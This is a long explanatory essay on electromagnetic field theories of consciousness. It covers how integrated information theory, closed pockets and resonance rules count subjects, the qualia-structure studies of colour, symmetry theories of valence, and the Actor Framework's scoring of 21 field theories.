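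None of this shows that brains contain pockets. The essay concedes that nobody has identified the right property of the field, found such structures at the right scale in a brain, or connected them with changes in the unity of experience. It also concedes that someone still has to say which part or aspect of a field counts. *Fixed buckets can't phenomenally bind*, another essay by Gómez-Emilsson, tries to avoid that choice with a toy model in which the dynamics set the boundaries. The model is a set of points joined by arrows that stand for influence, and a unit is any largest group in which you can get from each point to every other by following arrows. But if ordinary influence counts as an arrow, two people in conversation belong to one unit, since each influences the other, so the model needs a narrower notion of influence to yield separate people.

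### Integrated information theory

Integrated information theory has the most exact boundary rule of all. It is not a theory about fields, although Koch has told Gómez-Emilsson that its mathematics can apply to them. The rule works in four steps:

1. Describe a system as a set of units, such as neurons, with the probability of each next state given the present one.
2. Take some group of these units and calculate how much its present state specifies about its own causes and effects. Then work out how much of this is lost if the group is cut into separate parts, using the cut that does the least damage. The result is the group's system integrated information, φₛ.
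3. Compare the group with every other group that shares units with it. The group with the highest φₛ, called a complex, is a subject, and the groups that overlap it are not.
4. Set the complex aside and repeat the process with the remaining units.

According to *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022), this procedure divides everything into non-overlapping complexes. The third step, the exclusion postulate, removes everything "in between" two people. *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates* (2026) distinguishes φₛ, which the rule uses to choose between groups, from Φ, which measures the structure of causes and effects that a chosen group specifies, although people often describe the rule as picking the maximum of Φ.

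The rule gives a sharp boundary without any special physics, but some of its results are hard to believe. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed that a large enough two-dimensional grid of simple logic gates would have more integrated information than a human brain, even with every gate idle. Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious. The 2026 paper, which considers only systems of two-state units with no randomness, proves that infinitely many of them satisfy all the theory's postulates, with no upper limit on their integrated information.

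*Fixed buckets can't phenomenally bind* objects that someone outside the system would have to compare all the groups and declare a winner. This is a weak objection, since one tree in a forest is the tallest whether or not anybody measures them. The essay's stronger objection is that winning makes no physical difference. The neurons do the same thing either way, so you could stop being a subject because a larger group had overtaken you, with nothing changing inside your head.

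Percy and Gómez-Emilsson (2025), in *Integrated Information Theory and the Phenomenal Binding Problem*, ask what happens to you if your experience belongs to one group of neurons and a separate group elsewhere in your brain comes to have more integrated information. If you stay with the first group, there is now a second subject in your head with more integrated information than you. If you move to the new group, you jump across the brain without passing through the tissue in between. A supporter of the theory could consistently deny that a subject persists from one moment to the next, in which case nobody has to stay or jump. The pockets in Gómez-Emilsson's own theory are just as short-lived.

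### Fading fields, shared rhythms and attractors

McFadden has no single rule for where a subject ends, since he has relied both on the fluid that shields the brain and on the complexity of its field. Field theorists usually say a subject ends where the brain's field becomes too weak to tell from background noise. Lawrence Ward and Ramón Guevara, for example, write that the activity of unsynchronised neurons is lost in noise beyond a few centimetres. But the distance at which a signal can be detected depends on the detector. Averaging many EEG recordings can reveal responses that are invisible in any single one, and presumably this doesn't make the subject larger.

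Hunt and Schooler say that the slowest rhythm shared by a set of parts determines how far the subject extends. A slower rhythm gives signals more time to travel in each cycle, so it can link parts that are further apart. Hunt has proposed several indexes of how well rhythms match, but the match comes in degrees. He also suggests that each nested level of resonance may be a separate level of consciousness.

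Keppler and Shani hold that a subject exists where the brain and the zero-point field settle into a shared attractor. An attractor is a pattern that a system returns to after a small disturbance, as a pendulum clock returns to its usual swing after a nudge. Some modes of the field lock in phase with the brain while the rest are unaffected, which might give a clear boundary. However, attractors alone don't determine how many subjects there are. Two clocks in different cities each have an attractor, and the two clocks considered together also have one. Keppler and Shani also require a high degree of coherence, so the number of subjects must depend on coherence, but they haven't said how much of it makes two attractors into one.

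### Three test cases

These rules give different answers about two people in one room, a brain with surgically separated hemispheres, and two brains gradually joined by a cable.

| Rule | Two people in a room | Separated hemispheres | Brains joined by a cable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed pockets | Two people and many brief subjects | No answer yet | Two, unless their pockets join |
| Highest φₛ | Two people and many lesser subjects | Two, if the cut goes far enough | Two, then suddenly one |
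| Field above noise | Two, without an exact edge | One | Two, however thick the cable |
| Shared resonance | Two, and sometimes a group | Depends on the rhythm | One more shared subject for each rhythm that locks |
| Shared attractor | Two, if each brain is coherent only within itself | No answer | No answer |

Every rule can count the two people as separate subjects, but a rule may also allow a group to be a subject. On Hunt and Schooler's rule, the members of a choir share slow rhythms, so the choir may be a subject in addition to its singers. Some writers have welcomed this as an account of group consciousness. Integrated information theory cannot count both the singers and the choir, since they overlap, but for the same reason it could in principle count the choir alone. *Fixed buckets can't phenomenally bind* describes a hypothetical case in which two people are so absorbed in a game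 of Go that the pair has more integrated information than either player, at which point both players stop being conscious and only the pair is. Gómez-Emilsson allows that the link between two brains may always be too weak for this. That is very likely, since connections are much denser within a brain than between people, but the rule itself doesn't guarantee it.

The second case is real. To treat severe epilepsy, surgeons sometimes cut the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of nerve fibres between the two hemispheres. Afterwards, patients often cannot name an object shown on the left side of their view, which the right hemisphere processes, but can pick it out with their left hand. Researchers still disagree about whether such a patient is one subject or two. Integrated information theory gives the clearest explanation of why there might be two. *System Integrated Information* (2022) shows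 that "fault lines" in a system's connections lower its integrated information (φₛ), and the operation creates a very large one. Whether the whole brain then has less integrated information than a single hemisphere depends on the connections that remain deeper in the brain, and nobody can calculate φₛ for a system that size.

The noise rule gives the opposite answer, a single subject. The surgeon cuts fibres and not the field, and the hemispheres are still pressed together in the same fluid, so there is no gap where the field fades out. If there are really two subjects, this rule gives too few. McFadden could add that the hemispheres must also fire in step, but then synchrony would set the boundary. On Hunt and Schooler's rule, the hemispheres might still share slow rhythms through the deeper connections while their faster rhythms fall out of step. There would then be one slow subject with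 two faster ones inside it, and the theory doesn't determine which of them is the patient. On the pocket rule, the answer depends on where the pockets are. QRI suspects that the main one is mostly or entirely in the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that the operation doesn't touch. If so, the patient might remain a single subject with poorer information.

Suppose engineers connect two brains one artificial nerve fibre at a time. The integrated information of each brain stays about the same, while that of the pair rises. Under integrated information theory, when one more fibre raises the pair's value above that of either brain, a single new subject replaces the two original ones. QRI's wiki article illustrates this with a diagram of two identical networks, and argues that an arbitrarily small physical change should not have so large an effect on experience. Small changes can have large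 effects, as when water freezes, but ice behaves very differently from liquid water. The neurons behave almost exactly as they did before the last fibre was added.

This objection also applies to pockets. When two parallel wires carry equal currents in the same direction, some magnetic field lines circle only one wire, and others farther out circle both. Moving the wires slightly closer together makes some lines switch from circling one wire to circling both, though the field there hardly changes. So a very small change in the field can change its topology, just as a very small physical change can alter which system has the most integrated information in integrated information theory.

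Resonance may do better here than its critics allow. Gómez-Emilsson says that resonance fades gradually and so cannot give a hard edge. But in the standard model of two coupled rhythms, the difference φ between their phases changes as

dφ/dt = Δω − K sin φ

where Δω is the difference between their natural frequencies and K is the strength of the coupling. If K is smaller than Δω, the rhythms keep drifting past each other. Once K reaches Δω, they lock together and stay locked. Adding fibres to the cable raises K, so there is an exact point at which two rhythms become one, and their behaviour changes at that point too. Real brains are noisy and contain a great many rhythms, which would lock at different strengths. The two people would therefore merge rhythm by rhythm, with no single moment at which two subjects became one.

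On the noise rule and probably the pocket rule, the cable makes no difference to the number of subjects, because it carries nerve signals and leaves the two fields in separate skulls. *Don't forget the boundary problem!* suggests a similar view of conjoined twins who seem to share some awareness: they are two subjects receiving the same information. Each person would then learn what the other was thinking, but neither would have the other's experience. This is awkward because a cable with as many fibres as the corpus callosum, connected in the same way, could carry the same signals between two brains as the callosum carries between two hemispheres. The hemispheres would form one subject and the brains would form two, only because the hemispheres are closer together.

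## From the form of a field to the character of an experience

Even with a reliable rule for counting subjects, we would not know what any of them feels. To sort beings by the kind of experience they have, we would need psychophysical laws that link a system's physical structure to felt qualities, or qualia, such as the redness of red or the sting of a burn. Field theorists who have tried to state such a law usually assume that experience has a structure that can be described mathematically.

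### Experience as a mathematical object

Michael Johnson, who worked at QRI until 2021, calls this assumption qualia formalism. *Principia Qualia* (Johnson, 2016) defines it as the claim that for any conscious experience there exists, in principle, a mathematical object isomorphic to it. Two structures are isomorphic if we can pair off their elements so that every relation within one also holds between the matching elements of the other. Johnson thinks the object is a connected whole with a topology. More speculatively, he thinks it has distances, partly because colours combine like vectors and we experience space geometrically.

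His main argument is that nothing else in the history of science has proved unquantifiable. This argument is weak if physicists succeeded partly by setting aside the qualities they could not measure, as Goff's story about Galileo suggests. *A review of Principia Qualia* rejects Johnson's case for building a theory up from physics, but finds his list of requirements for a theory "overall correct".

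To know what the experience is like, we would need to know both the object and which of its mathematical properties go with which felt qualities. Johnson calls matching the properties to the qualities the translation problem. A field theorist therefore has to explain how to get the object from the field and how to translate it.

Cube Flipper's LessWrong essay *If digital computers are conscious* (2026) attempts both. It proposes, as a prototype, that the object is "the gauge-invariant and diffeomorphism-invariant topology of the field configuration" in a bounded region. Gauge-invariant features do not depend on arbitrary choices of description, such as where we set zero potential. Diffeomorphism-invariant features are unchanged by any smooth stretching or bending.

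Cube Flipper uses symmetry to translate the form of a field into the character of an experience. A symmetry of a structure is a change that leaves it as it was, such as a quarter turn of a square, and all its symmetries form its symmetry group. Cube Flipper suggests that if a family of qualities, such as the colours, has a certain symmetry group, some structure in the field should have the same group. Neuroscientists could then search the brain for that structure. They could also examine the field of an unfamiliar system and predict what sort of qualities it experiences, which a classification would need.

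### The colour example

Colours differ in hue, saturation and lightness. The hues form a circle, from red through orange, yellow, green, blue and purple back to red. Greys are in the middle, and a colour's saturation is its distance from them. Some hues, such as red and green, are opposites. We can see a yellowish red, which is orange, but not a reddish green.

The eye has three types of cone cell, which respond most to long, medium and short wavelengths of light. If we call their responses L, M and S, cells in the thalamus pass on roughly these combinations:

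L − M (red against green)

S − (L + M) (blue against yellow)

L + M (light against dark)

This is called opponent coding. It resembles colour experience better than the cone responses do, because it has opposite pairs with a neutral point between them. However, neither signal's endpoints match the hues that people pick out as pure. A change in L − M alone runs from cherry red to teal, and a change in the second signal runs from violet to yellowish green. Cube Flipper notes that the primary visual cortex uses something closer to separate codes for hue, saturation and lightness.

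To match the experience, a field would need a similar range of states. For example, suppose that the field in some part of the brain is always a mixture of three basic patterns, R, Y and W:

field = a·R + b·Y + c·W

Positive *a* corresponds to red and negative *a* to green, positive *b* to yellow and negative *b* to blue, and *c* gives the lightness. Orange has positive *a* and *b*, grey has *a* = *b* = 0, and saturation is √(a² + b²). A reddish green is impossible because *a* cannot be positive and negative at once. The match would be good if states differed more when the colours looked more different, and if dreaming of a colour produced the same patterns as seeing it. Nobody has found such patterns, and if someone did, the neurons producing them would presumably have a matching structure too, so the discovery would not favour fields over neurons.

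American analogue television broadcasts were fields with roughly this structure. The phase of a wave carried the hue, its amplitude carried the saturation, and a separate signal carried the lightness. Cube Flipper accepts consequences of this kind, writing that a knee could experience red if its field had the right structure. But the proposed law applies only to bounded regions, so a supporter could exclude broadcasts by arguing that they lack a boundary.

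A more serious difficulty is that the law keeps only the field's topology, which ignores distances. Orange is closer to red than to blue, but smooth stretching can move nearby points far apart without changing the topology. Small smooth changes also usually preserve topology. So when a light fades slowly from red to orange, the field's topology should either stay the same, in which case the experience should not change, or change in jumps.

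Cube Flipper ignores distances because the visual cortex's map of what we see is badly warped. A point at distance *r* and angle θ from the centre of gaze lands at roughly (log *r*, θ), which turns a circle around that centre into a straight line. We still see a circle, so the law has to ignore the warping. But a law that ignores all smooth warping treats a circle and an ellipse as the same, and we can easily see the difference.

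The essay quotes the vision researcher Steven Lehar, who argued that a warped image holds the same information as the original if the connections within the brain are warped in the same way. This may solve the problem, but it makes the shape we see depend on how neurons are connected, not just on the form of the field.

### Comparing people's colours

Naotsugu Tsuchiya, Masafumi Oizumi and their colleagues study the structure of experience without assuming a field theory. They show people many pairs of colours, ask how similar the two colours in each pair look, and call the resulting pattern of similarities a qualia structure. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, used 93 colours, which make 4,278 pairs. They divided many participants into groups, pooled each group's answers, and represented the colours as points for each group, with similar colours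 close together.

They then looked for the best match between two groups' structures without telling the computer which colour was which. The method, called Gromov-Wasserstein optimal transport, minimises

Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ

Here Dᵢⱼ is the distance between colours *i* and *j* in one group, and D′ₖₗ is the distance between colours *k* and *l* in the other. Γᵢₖ is how strongly the method matches *i* with *k*. The sum is small when colours that are close together in one group are matched with colours that are close together in the other, whether or not red is matched with red.

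Among people with typical colour vision, the best match paired the colours correctly. The structures of colour-blind participants could not be aligned with those of the others. The first result shows that the groups with typical vision share an arrangement of colours irregular enough to have one clearly best match, but not that any two individuals share it. In *Triadic comparisons reveal representational motifs in human color perception*, Zimnicki and Rogers built a separate three-dimensional map of 58 colours for each participant and found structured differences between people.

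Similarity judgements also may not reveal qualities at all. New Scientist described the work as "the strongest evidence yet" that people share colour experiences, but IAI's *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken* rejects that conclusion. Moriguchi and colleagues reported that children's colour structures differ subtly from adults'. Bosten and Franklin (2025), in *Do color similarity judgments vary with age, and do they reveal anything about qualia?*, replied that greater noise in the children's answers could explain the difference. They also thought it unclear whether the results reveal anything about qualia.

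Tsuchiya and Oizumi's group has also given a reason for caution. *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures of humans and large language models* (2023) applied the same method to GPT models and found that GPT-4's judgements of the 93 colours aligned well with those of people with typical vision. A model can learn from text that orange is like red, and people may also rely partly on what they have learnt, such as the colour wheel, especially for colours with little in common. Unless GPT-4 sees colours, this result means that two systems can judge colours alike without having the same experiences.

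*Principal bundle geometry of qualia* proposes that we call two people's structures equivalent only if the whole structures, not just parts of them, align very well. This higher standard would make a false match less likely, but we would still be comparing only relations.

### What a theory can refer to

Johannes Kleiner's formal account in *Mathematical Models of Consciousness* (2019) explains why such studies can compare only relations. Kleiner calls an aspect of experience non-collatable if no reasonable method can establish whether two subjects both experience it, and defines qualia as the non-collatable aspects. Relations between qualia can still be collatable. For example, two people cannot compare their reds directly, but they can agree that red is more like orange than like blue.

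Each person can therefore label their own qualities, but nobody can check one person's labels against another's. Kleiner uses the labels and relations to construct an "experience space", and shows that non-collatability implies a symmetry in any model of consciousness. Roughly, relabelling the qualities while preserving their relations must not affect the model's predictions. Suppose hues formed a perfectly regular circle and I numbered them from 0 to 360. Adding 90 to every number would describe my experience equally well, so a model could predict how my hues relate to each other, but not which quality any number stands for.

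Max Hodak, a former president of Neuralink, takes a similar view. Cube Flipper quotes him as saying that your red is my red "up to a gauge transform". In physics, two descriptions that differ by a gauge transformation describe the same situation, so this suggests that no real difference remains once the relations match. Kleiner's framework leaves open whether one does.

Panpsychists who rely on Russell's argument cannot easily accept Hodak's answer. Their argument starts from the claim that physicists describe the structure of things and leave out their inner quality. If a quality is nothing more than structure, the argument fails. If it is something more, a law about structure alone leaves out what panpsychists wanted to explain.

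### Choosing between laws by simplicity

Several psychophysical laws could fit everything people report. Cube Flipper proposes choosing between them by simplicity, using Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction. We write each hypothesis as a computer program that reproduces our observations, and give a program of *L* bits a starting weight of 2⁻ᴸ. A program 10 bits shorter than another starts with 1,024 times the weight.

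Abram Demski, who heard Cube Flipper give the argument in a talk, set it out in *Does SI Disfavor Computationalism?* It has five premises:

1. We should believe what Solomonoff induction would believe.
2. A good model of our observations contains a theory of physics, a "phenomenal bridge" that gives the experience of any region of space-time, and a pointer to the region that is us.
3. The bridge is shorter if experience depends on something physical, such as a field pattern, than if it depends on computation.
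4. The physical bridge fits our experience at least as well.
5. Whatever bridge we should accept for ourselves is our theory of consciousness in general.

The conclusion is that we should prefer physical theories to computational ones. The third premise is the most important. A field law only has to pick out a pattern in the field, while a computational law would have to go from fields to voltages, then to bits, then to numbers and programs. Cube Flipper finds it absurd that a basic law of nature would include the engineering standard for floating-point numbers, the format in which computers store decimals.

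Demski is a computationalist and suspects that the third premise is false. With a short, general definition of when a physical system carries out a computation, the law would not need a separate rule for every layer. But Demski concedes that nobody has found such a definition, and that even with one the computational bridge might still be longer, because it starts from physics in either case.

One reader of Demski's post replied that a computational state contains less information than a full physical state, so it should be no harder to map to experience. Another asked whether a physical law would need a new entry for every material that could support a mind. A supporter of field theories can answer that different materials would produce different experiences.

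Both sides are comparing the lengths of laws that nobody has written. A complete bridge law must include the translation from field patterns to experiences such as red, sour and pain, and Cube Flipper's law is short partly because it omits this translation. A computational law needs one too, but it might be shorter, since hue, saturation and lightness may be easier to find in a description of what the brain computes than in the field's values at millions of points. The argument is a good challenge to computationalists to define computation, but it does not yet show that field laws are simpler.

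### Inverted colours

John Locke wondered in the seventeenth century whether a violet might look to one person as a marigold looks to another, without anyone finding out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers, including Nagel, have held that the quality of an experience can vary while what it represents stays the same.

If colour space were perfectly regular, Locke's case would be easy to construct. In the formula for the field, changing *a* to −*a* for every colour swaps red and green and leaves all the distances unchanged. A law that used only those distances would not determine which of two people saw red.

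Real colour space is asymmetric. The most vivid yellow is light and the most vivid blue is dark, so a swap of yellow and blue would show up in people's judgements. This asymmetry helps Tsuchiya's team but is a problem for the proposal about symmetry groups. The symmetry group of a structure with no symmetries contains only the change that does nothing, so all such structures have the same group. Finding that group in a field would therefore be no evidence of colour. It would be better to require the field to match the whole structure, including distances, but Cube Flipper's topological law discards distances.

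Inversion also threatens an advantage claimed for field theories. Demski notes that it is hard to determine under a computational theory whether my red is the same as yours, because it is arbitrary which signal we call 1 and which 0. A field theory could avoid this problem by identifying red with one particular configuration wherever it occurs, but not if it identifies red only by its place in a structure.

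### One structure, several senses

A different set of qualities could also have the same arrangement as the colours. Jones and LaRock's *Are Qualia Computations or Substances?* describes two theories that happen to illustrate this. Paul Churchland represented each colour as a point in a cube, with one axis for each type of cone. Another theory represents emotions as points in a cube whose axes are levels of serotonin, dopamine and noradrenaline, with anger, joy, shame and five other emotions at the corners. The two cubes have the same 48 symmetries. If we knew only that a system's states formed a cube, we could not say whether it experienced colours or emotions.

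Supporters of integrated information theory can reply that even a single quality such as blue has an enormously complicated structure, because it has to differ from every other possible experience, including sounds and smells. Two such structures are unlikely to match by chance. This reply is reasonable for creatures with as many kinds of experience as we have, but it helps less with a simple field that has only one family of qualities. A classification of unfamiliar beings would presumably include many such fields.

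Jones and LaRock argue instead that the circuits for different senses are too similar to explain why the qualities differ so much. They suggest that qualities come from the substances in sensory detectors and the electromagnetic field they create. This could explain why colours feel different from moods. But if each substance simply has its own quality, the law only lists which quality goes with which substance, and we could not extend it to a being made of other substances.

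### A single patch of colour

Some experiences have too little structure to be told apart by it. If you put half a ping-pong ball over each eye and shine a red light on them, you see an almost even red until your eyes adapt and the colour fades. If the light is green, you see an almost even green. Every part of each visual field looks like every other part, so a law that uses only the structure within the experience cannot distinguish the red experience from the green one. This is a version of the quality combination problem.

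The usual response is to define a quality by its relations to other experiences. *Towards a Mathematical Structure of Global Phenomenal Consciousness* describes this approach, in which the redness of red consists in being more similar to orange than to blue, and so on. That distinguishes the two patches, but while you look at the red, the orange and the blue are only possible states of the field. A field law that defines qualities this way has to refer to all of a system's possible states, which depend on its neurons or other machinery. It then has much in common with the functional and computational theories it was meant to replace.

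Kleiner's *Towards a structural turn in consciousness science* examines what people assume when they expect experience and the brain to be isomorphic. The patch shows one such assumption. Johnson's object is supposed to match a single experience, whereas a similarity structure describes a range of possible experiences, and evidence for a similarity structure is not evidence that Johnson's object exists.

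### Pleasure and pain

For ethical purposes, the most useful property to infer from a field would be valence, how good or bad an experience feels. Johnson expects valence to be built into the mathematical object and proposes that the more symmetric the object, the more pleasant the experience. His evidence comes partly from music. Infants of two and four months seem to prefer consonant sounds, and hearing two favourite songs at once is worse than hearing one.

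Nobody has yet said how to measure the symmetry. An even grey view is more symmetric than a symphony, but hardly more enjoyable. Johnson can reply that the symmetry of the whole experience matters, including thoughts and bodily feelings, but we would need the mathematical object that represents the whole experience to check. A scale that runs from no symmetry to a great deal of it also has no obvious neutral point. Pain is not just an absence of pleasure, so the theory has to say where on that scale neutral experience ends and unpleasant experience begins.

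Gómez-Emilsson (2025), in *From Neural Activity to Field Topology*, applies the idea to fields. In his two-dimensional simulations, a coupling pattern meant to represent the drug DMT fills a field with vortices, while one meant to represent 5-MeO-DMT smooths almost all of them away. He connects the smooth field with the overwhelming sense of unity that 5-MeO-DMT users report, and expects DMT to have mixed valence. He says QRI is still developing formulas for the valence of a field and has no concrete results.

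As a test, Johnson suggested stimulating the thalamus with weak magnetic pulses, either at harmonious frequencies (1, 2, 4, 6, 8 cycles a second and so on) or at slightly mistuned ones (1.01, 2.01, 3.98 and so on). He predicts that the harmonious set will feel much better. No mistuned frequency differs from its harmonious counterpart by more than 0.07 cycles a second, so each pair takes at least 14 seconds to drift apart by a full cycle. Over any single second, the mistuned pulses nearly match harmonious pulses that started at different moments. If a subject lasts only milliseconds, as Gómez-Emilsson supposes, it is hard to see how it could register the difference.

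A reader of Johnson's extract also objected that symmetry might cause pleasure without being pleasure. The reader added that nausea, rage and fear can become euphoric when people stop suppressing them, which suggests that a sensation's valence depends on how the rest of the mind responds to it. Demski thinks that suffering requires something that wants the state to stop. Others answered that a toothache feels bad on its own, though one reported that pain changes dramatically when the aversion to it goes away.

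This disagreement matters for beings unlike us. If valence is a property of a field's form, we might be able to detect suffering in a system whose behaviour we don't understand. If valence depends on what the system wants, we would first have to find out whether the system wants anything.

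## Identifying and classifying experiencing beings

A psychophysical law for fields would apply to every field, including those where hardly anyone now suspects experience. In *The Multiple Realizability of Sentience in Living Systems and Beyond* (2023), the neural tissue engineer Nicolas Rouleau and the developmental biologist Michael Levin ask how we might recognise "hidden subjects in the world", partly because we may have obligations to them. They suspect that sentient systems are common and that we overlook them because many work at unfamiliar scales of time and space.

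### From a basic medium to a list of possible beings

The case for a classification has four steps:

1. Experience belongs to a basic medium, such as the electromagnetic field.
2. Every experiencing being is some organisation of that medium.
3. A psychophysical law determines which organisations are experiencing beings and what each of them experiences.
4. So the ways in which the medium can be organised determine which experiencing beings are possible, including kinds that nobody has met.

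Crystallographers once reached a conclusion of this form. A crystal is an arrangement that repeats in three dimensions, and in 1891 Evgraf Fedorov and Arthur Schoenflies independently showed that such an arrangement can have only 230 types of symmetry, 21 years before X-ray diffraction let scientists work out where the atoms in a crystal are. But Fedorov and Schoenflies knew from the start what counted as a crystal, and there is no agreed account of which arrangements of a field count as a subject. Almost everything therefore depends on the third step, since the first two narrow the possibilities very little, because Maxwell's equations allow an unlimited variety of fields.

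We can expect unfamiliar kinds of conscious beings even without a field theory. *Why Consciousness Might Not Belong to Us Alone* (Thompson, 2026) describes an argument by Eric Schwitzgebel and Jeremy Pober that starts from the size of the universe. They conservatively estimate that it has contained at least a thousand behaviourally sophisticated civilisations. If life can develop under very different chemical conditions, it would be odd if all of them had the biochemistry found on Earth. This is a better reason to expect unfamiliar conscious beings than panpsychism provides, because it doesn't depend on any view of what experience is. However, it covers only beings whose behaviour we would recognise as sophisticated, and a field theory is supposed to help with the others.

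In Levin's own version of the idea, set out in *A Platonic Space background for questions in consciousness*, minds are patterns in a non-physical realm that also contains the truths of mathematics, and bodies are interfaces through which these patterns affect the world. One of his research aims is a "basic taxonomy" of the patterns. The reasoning follows the same four steps with a different medium, so someone could accept that experience is basic and still have no reason to look for new beings in fields.

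In *Carving Nature at its Joints*, McFadden (2023) judges theories of consciousness by how well they predict which entities, structures and states are conscious. He compares his cemi theory with integrated information theory and global workspace theory, which holds that information is conscious when it is available throughout the brain.

### What we would want to know about an octopus

Classifying an octopus would require a test for whether it has any experience at all, and then a way to count the subjects in it. The count is unclear because more than half of its roughly 500 million neurons are in its arms, and a severed arm will still pull away from something harmful. *Where Is It Like to Be an Octopus?* questions the assumptions that each organism has only one conscious field and that only a central nervous system can produce one. If these assumptions are wrong, as the paper suggests, an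 octopus might be nine subjects, one for the brain and one for each arm.

We would also want a scale of complexity, to compare an arm's experience with the brain's, and an account of the kinds of quality involved. An octopus tastes with its suckers, for instance, and nobody knows whether it experiences touch and taste separately. We would need to know the valence of the experience to tell whether an injury to an arm hurts, and whom it hurts. We would also want to know whether the experience affects what the arm does, or whether the arm would withdraw in the same way without it.

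Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. A reliable way to count subjects might show that an octopus contains nine of them without showing what any of them feels. For someone deciding how to treat octopuses, whether those feelings are pleasant or unpleasant might matter more than the number of subjects.

### The Actor Framework

*The “Actor Framework” for artificial consciousness* (2025) is the fullest attempt to say what a theory of consciousness must specify. It is by Percy, Parra-Hinojosa and colleagues, including Andrés Gómez-Emilsson, Percy's co-author on the closed-pocket proposal. The framework applies to any system, though they wrote it with artificial ones in mind. They argue that knowing there is consciousness somewhere in a system isn't enough. If a computer is conscious, we would also need to know whether the subject is a logic gate, a program or the whole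 processor, and whether it feels better when it makes fewer errors or when it runs faster.

The framework consists of seven questions:

1. Minimum condition: what does it take for the simplest experience to occur?
2. Complexity driver: what makes some experiences more complex than others?
3. Boundary builder: what marks off one experience, or one subject, from another?
4. Boundary transit: how does information get across that boundary?
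5. Content engine: what determines what the subject experiences, including how good or bad it feels?
6. Action space: what can the system do at the level at which it has experiences?
7. Moral actor: what kinds of moral agents are likely to arise?

The fifth question combines quality and valence, which is a drawback because a theory could explain why an experience is painful without explaining why it is also stinging. The seventh question is about how conscious beings would treat others. Percy and colleagues expect a being that believes all subjects are really one to act very differently from a solipsist, who believes that only they exist. This is separate from whether we owe the being anything, although a theory that addressed neither question would have little practical use.

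### Scoring 21 field theories

In August 2025 Percy and colleagues looked for field theories to test against the framework. They searched Scopus, which returned 289 papers, read through more than 300 theories on the Landscape of Consciousness website, and had three language models look for others. A theory qualified if it treated fields as real rather than as a mathematical convenience, if physicists could in principle work with those fields, and if they were central to its account of consciousness. They generally left out theories that conflict with known physics, for example by adding a new field to the Standard Model. This left 21 theories.

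Each theory then received a score from 0 to 5 on each question. A theory scores 0 if it has little or nothing on the question, 1 for a general principle or an analogy, and 2 for a clear idea without a precise mechanism. It scores 3 for a specific mechanism with some measurable quantities, 4 for a full answer that would let someone assess many human and artificial systems, and 5 for an answer that experiments have validated.

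| Question | Highest score | Theories scoring 3 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum condition | 3 | 7 |
| Complexity driver | 3 | 3 |
| Boundary builder | 3 | 7 |
| Boundary transit | 4 | 13 |
| Content engine | 2 | 0 |
| Action space | 3 | 1 |
| Moral actor | 1 | 0 |

Five theories score 3 or more on three questions, and none does so on more than three. The five are those of Pockett, the Fingelkurts brothers, McFadden and Keppler, and a 1996 theory by Mari Jibu, Karl Pribram and Kunio Yasue about ordered water in the brain. Eighteen of the 21 theories score 0 on the moral question, and the other three score 1.

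The theories best explain how information enters consciousness, probably because psychologists have spent decades comparing what people notice with what they miss. But this helps us least in classifying unfamiliar beings. The theories explain the content of experience much less well, and none has a mechanism for it. We would need to explain content to sort beings by the kind of experience they have, so we could at best use these theories to sort them by whether they are conscious and where each one ends.

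The only score of 4 went to Pockett, for an account of how visual information becomes conscious. On her theory, the first pass of signals through layer 4 of the primary visual cortex is unconscious, and awareness requires a feedback loop that ends in layer 1 and produces a strong local field. This account is admirably specific, but it concerns layers of the cortex that many animals and all machines lack, so it is hard to see how it meets the definition of a 4.

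Percy and colleagues point out that the scores measure how detailed a theory is, not how plausible it is. Rupert Sheldrake's theory of morphic fields, which biologists generally reject, gets a 2 on five of the seven questions, much like Hunt and Schooler's theory. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy's own proposal about closed pockets isn't on the list, though the paper later recommends field topology as a way forward. The proposal would presumably score well on boundaries and poorly on content.

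### Numbers taken from human brains

Even a score of 3 can be less useful than it sounds, because the measurable quantities come from people. In McFadden's theory, a field needs a strength of about 2 to 4 millivolts per millimetre to influence neurons, a threshold that can't be applied to a system without neurons. Percy and colleagues suggest instead counting any field that affects a component that influences what the system does. But this rule provides no natural threshold, since a very weak field might trigger a single neuron that was about to fire and have no effect on billions of others.

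The theory also requires the field to encode complex information, and there are several ways to measure complexity. One is Shannon entropy, which is highest when every value of the field is equally likely. By that measure, radio static is more complex than a symphony. Other measures are based on patterns at many frequencies or on a match between the shape of the field and the groups of neurons that produce it. These measures could easily rank the same two systems in opposite orders.

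As summarised in the framework paper, McFadden's theory attributes minimal awareness to any system with complex information in its electromagnetic field. The radio waves passing over a city meet that condition, since they carry millions of phone calls and films, and they also influence what phones and televisions do. McFadden could answer that these signals do not interact with one another, whereas the fields of different neurons in a brain interfere, and the combined field affects all the neurons. That seems a fair answer, but it adds a requirement that anyone using the theory to look for new beings would need to know in advance.

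Operational architectonics has a similar difficulty. The steady stretches in a human EEG last from about 100 to 900 milliseconds, depending on the rhythm, and no one would expect that range to hold for a system a million times faster. Percy and colleagues suggest looking for stretches that last longer than a signal takes to cross the whole device. This would be a step towards a general theory because it gives a reason why the durations measured in human brains might matter.

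### Four systems and four theories

The table applies four field theories to a waking human brain, a brain in a generalised seizure (one that involves both hemispheres and leaves the patient unaware), a liver, and a digital chip that simulates a brain. "No verdict" means neither the theory's published conditions nor the framework paper's summary of them settles the case. Any text after "No verdict" is an inference from those conditions.

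| System | McFadden's cemi theory | Operational architectonics | Keppler's zero-point field theory | Closed pockets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waking brain | Conscious | Conscious | Conscious | One main subject and many brief ones |
| Brain in a generalised seizure | Not conscious | No verdict; probably little or no experience | No verdict; perhaps a lot of very simple experience | No verdict |
| Liver | No verdict; probably not conscious | No verdict; it has no groups of neurons | No verdict; depends on which molecules can resonate | No verdict; depends on whether it contains pockets |
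| Chip simulating a brain | No complex experience | No complex experience | No complex experience | No verdict; probably not the simulated person's experience |

The table covers only whether experience is present, and eight of its 16 entries have no verdict. If it also covered the quality and valence of experience, it would be almost empty.

Seizures in which the patient loses awareness are a better test of field theories than the waking brain, which every theory started from. The brain's field is stronger and more orderly than usual during these seizures, so a theory that equated more experience with a stronger or more synchronised field would wrongly predict more experience. McFadden's theory avoids this error because it requires complex information as well as synchrony.

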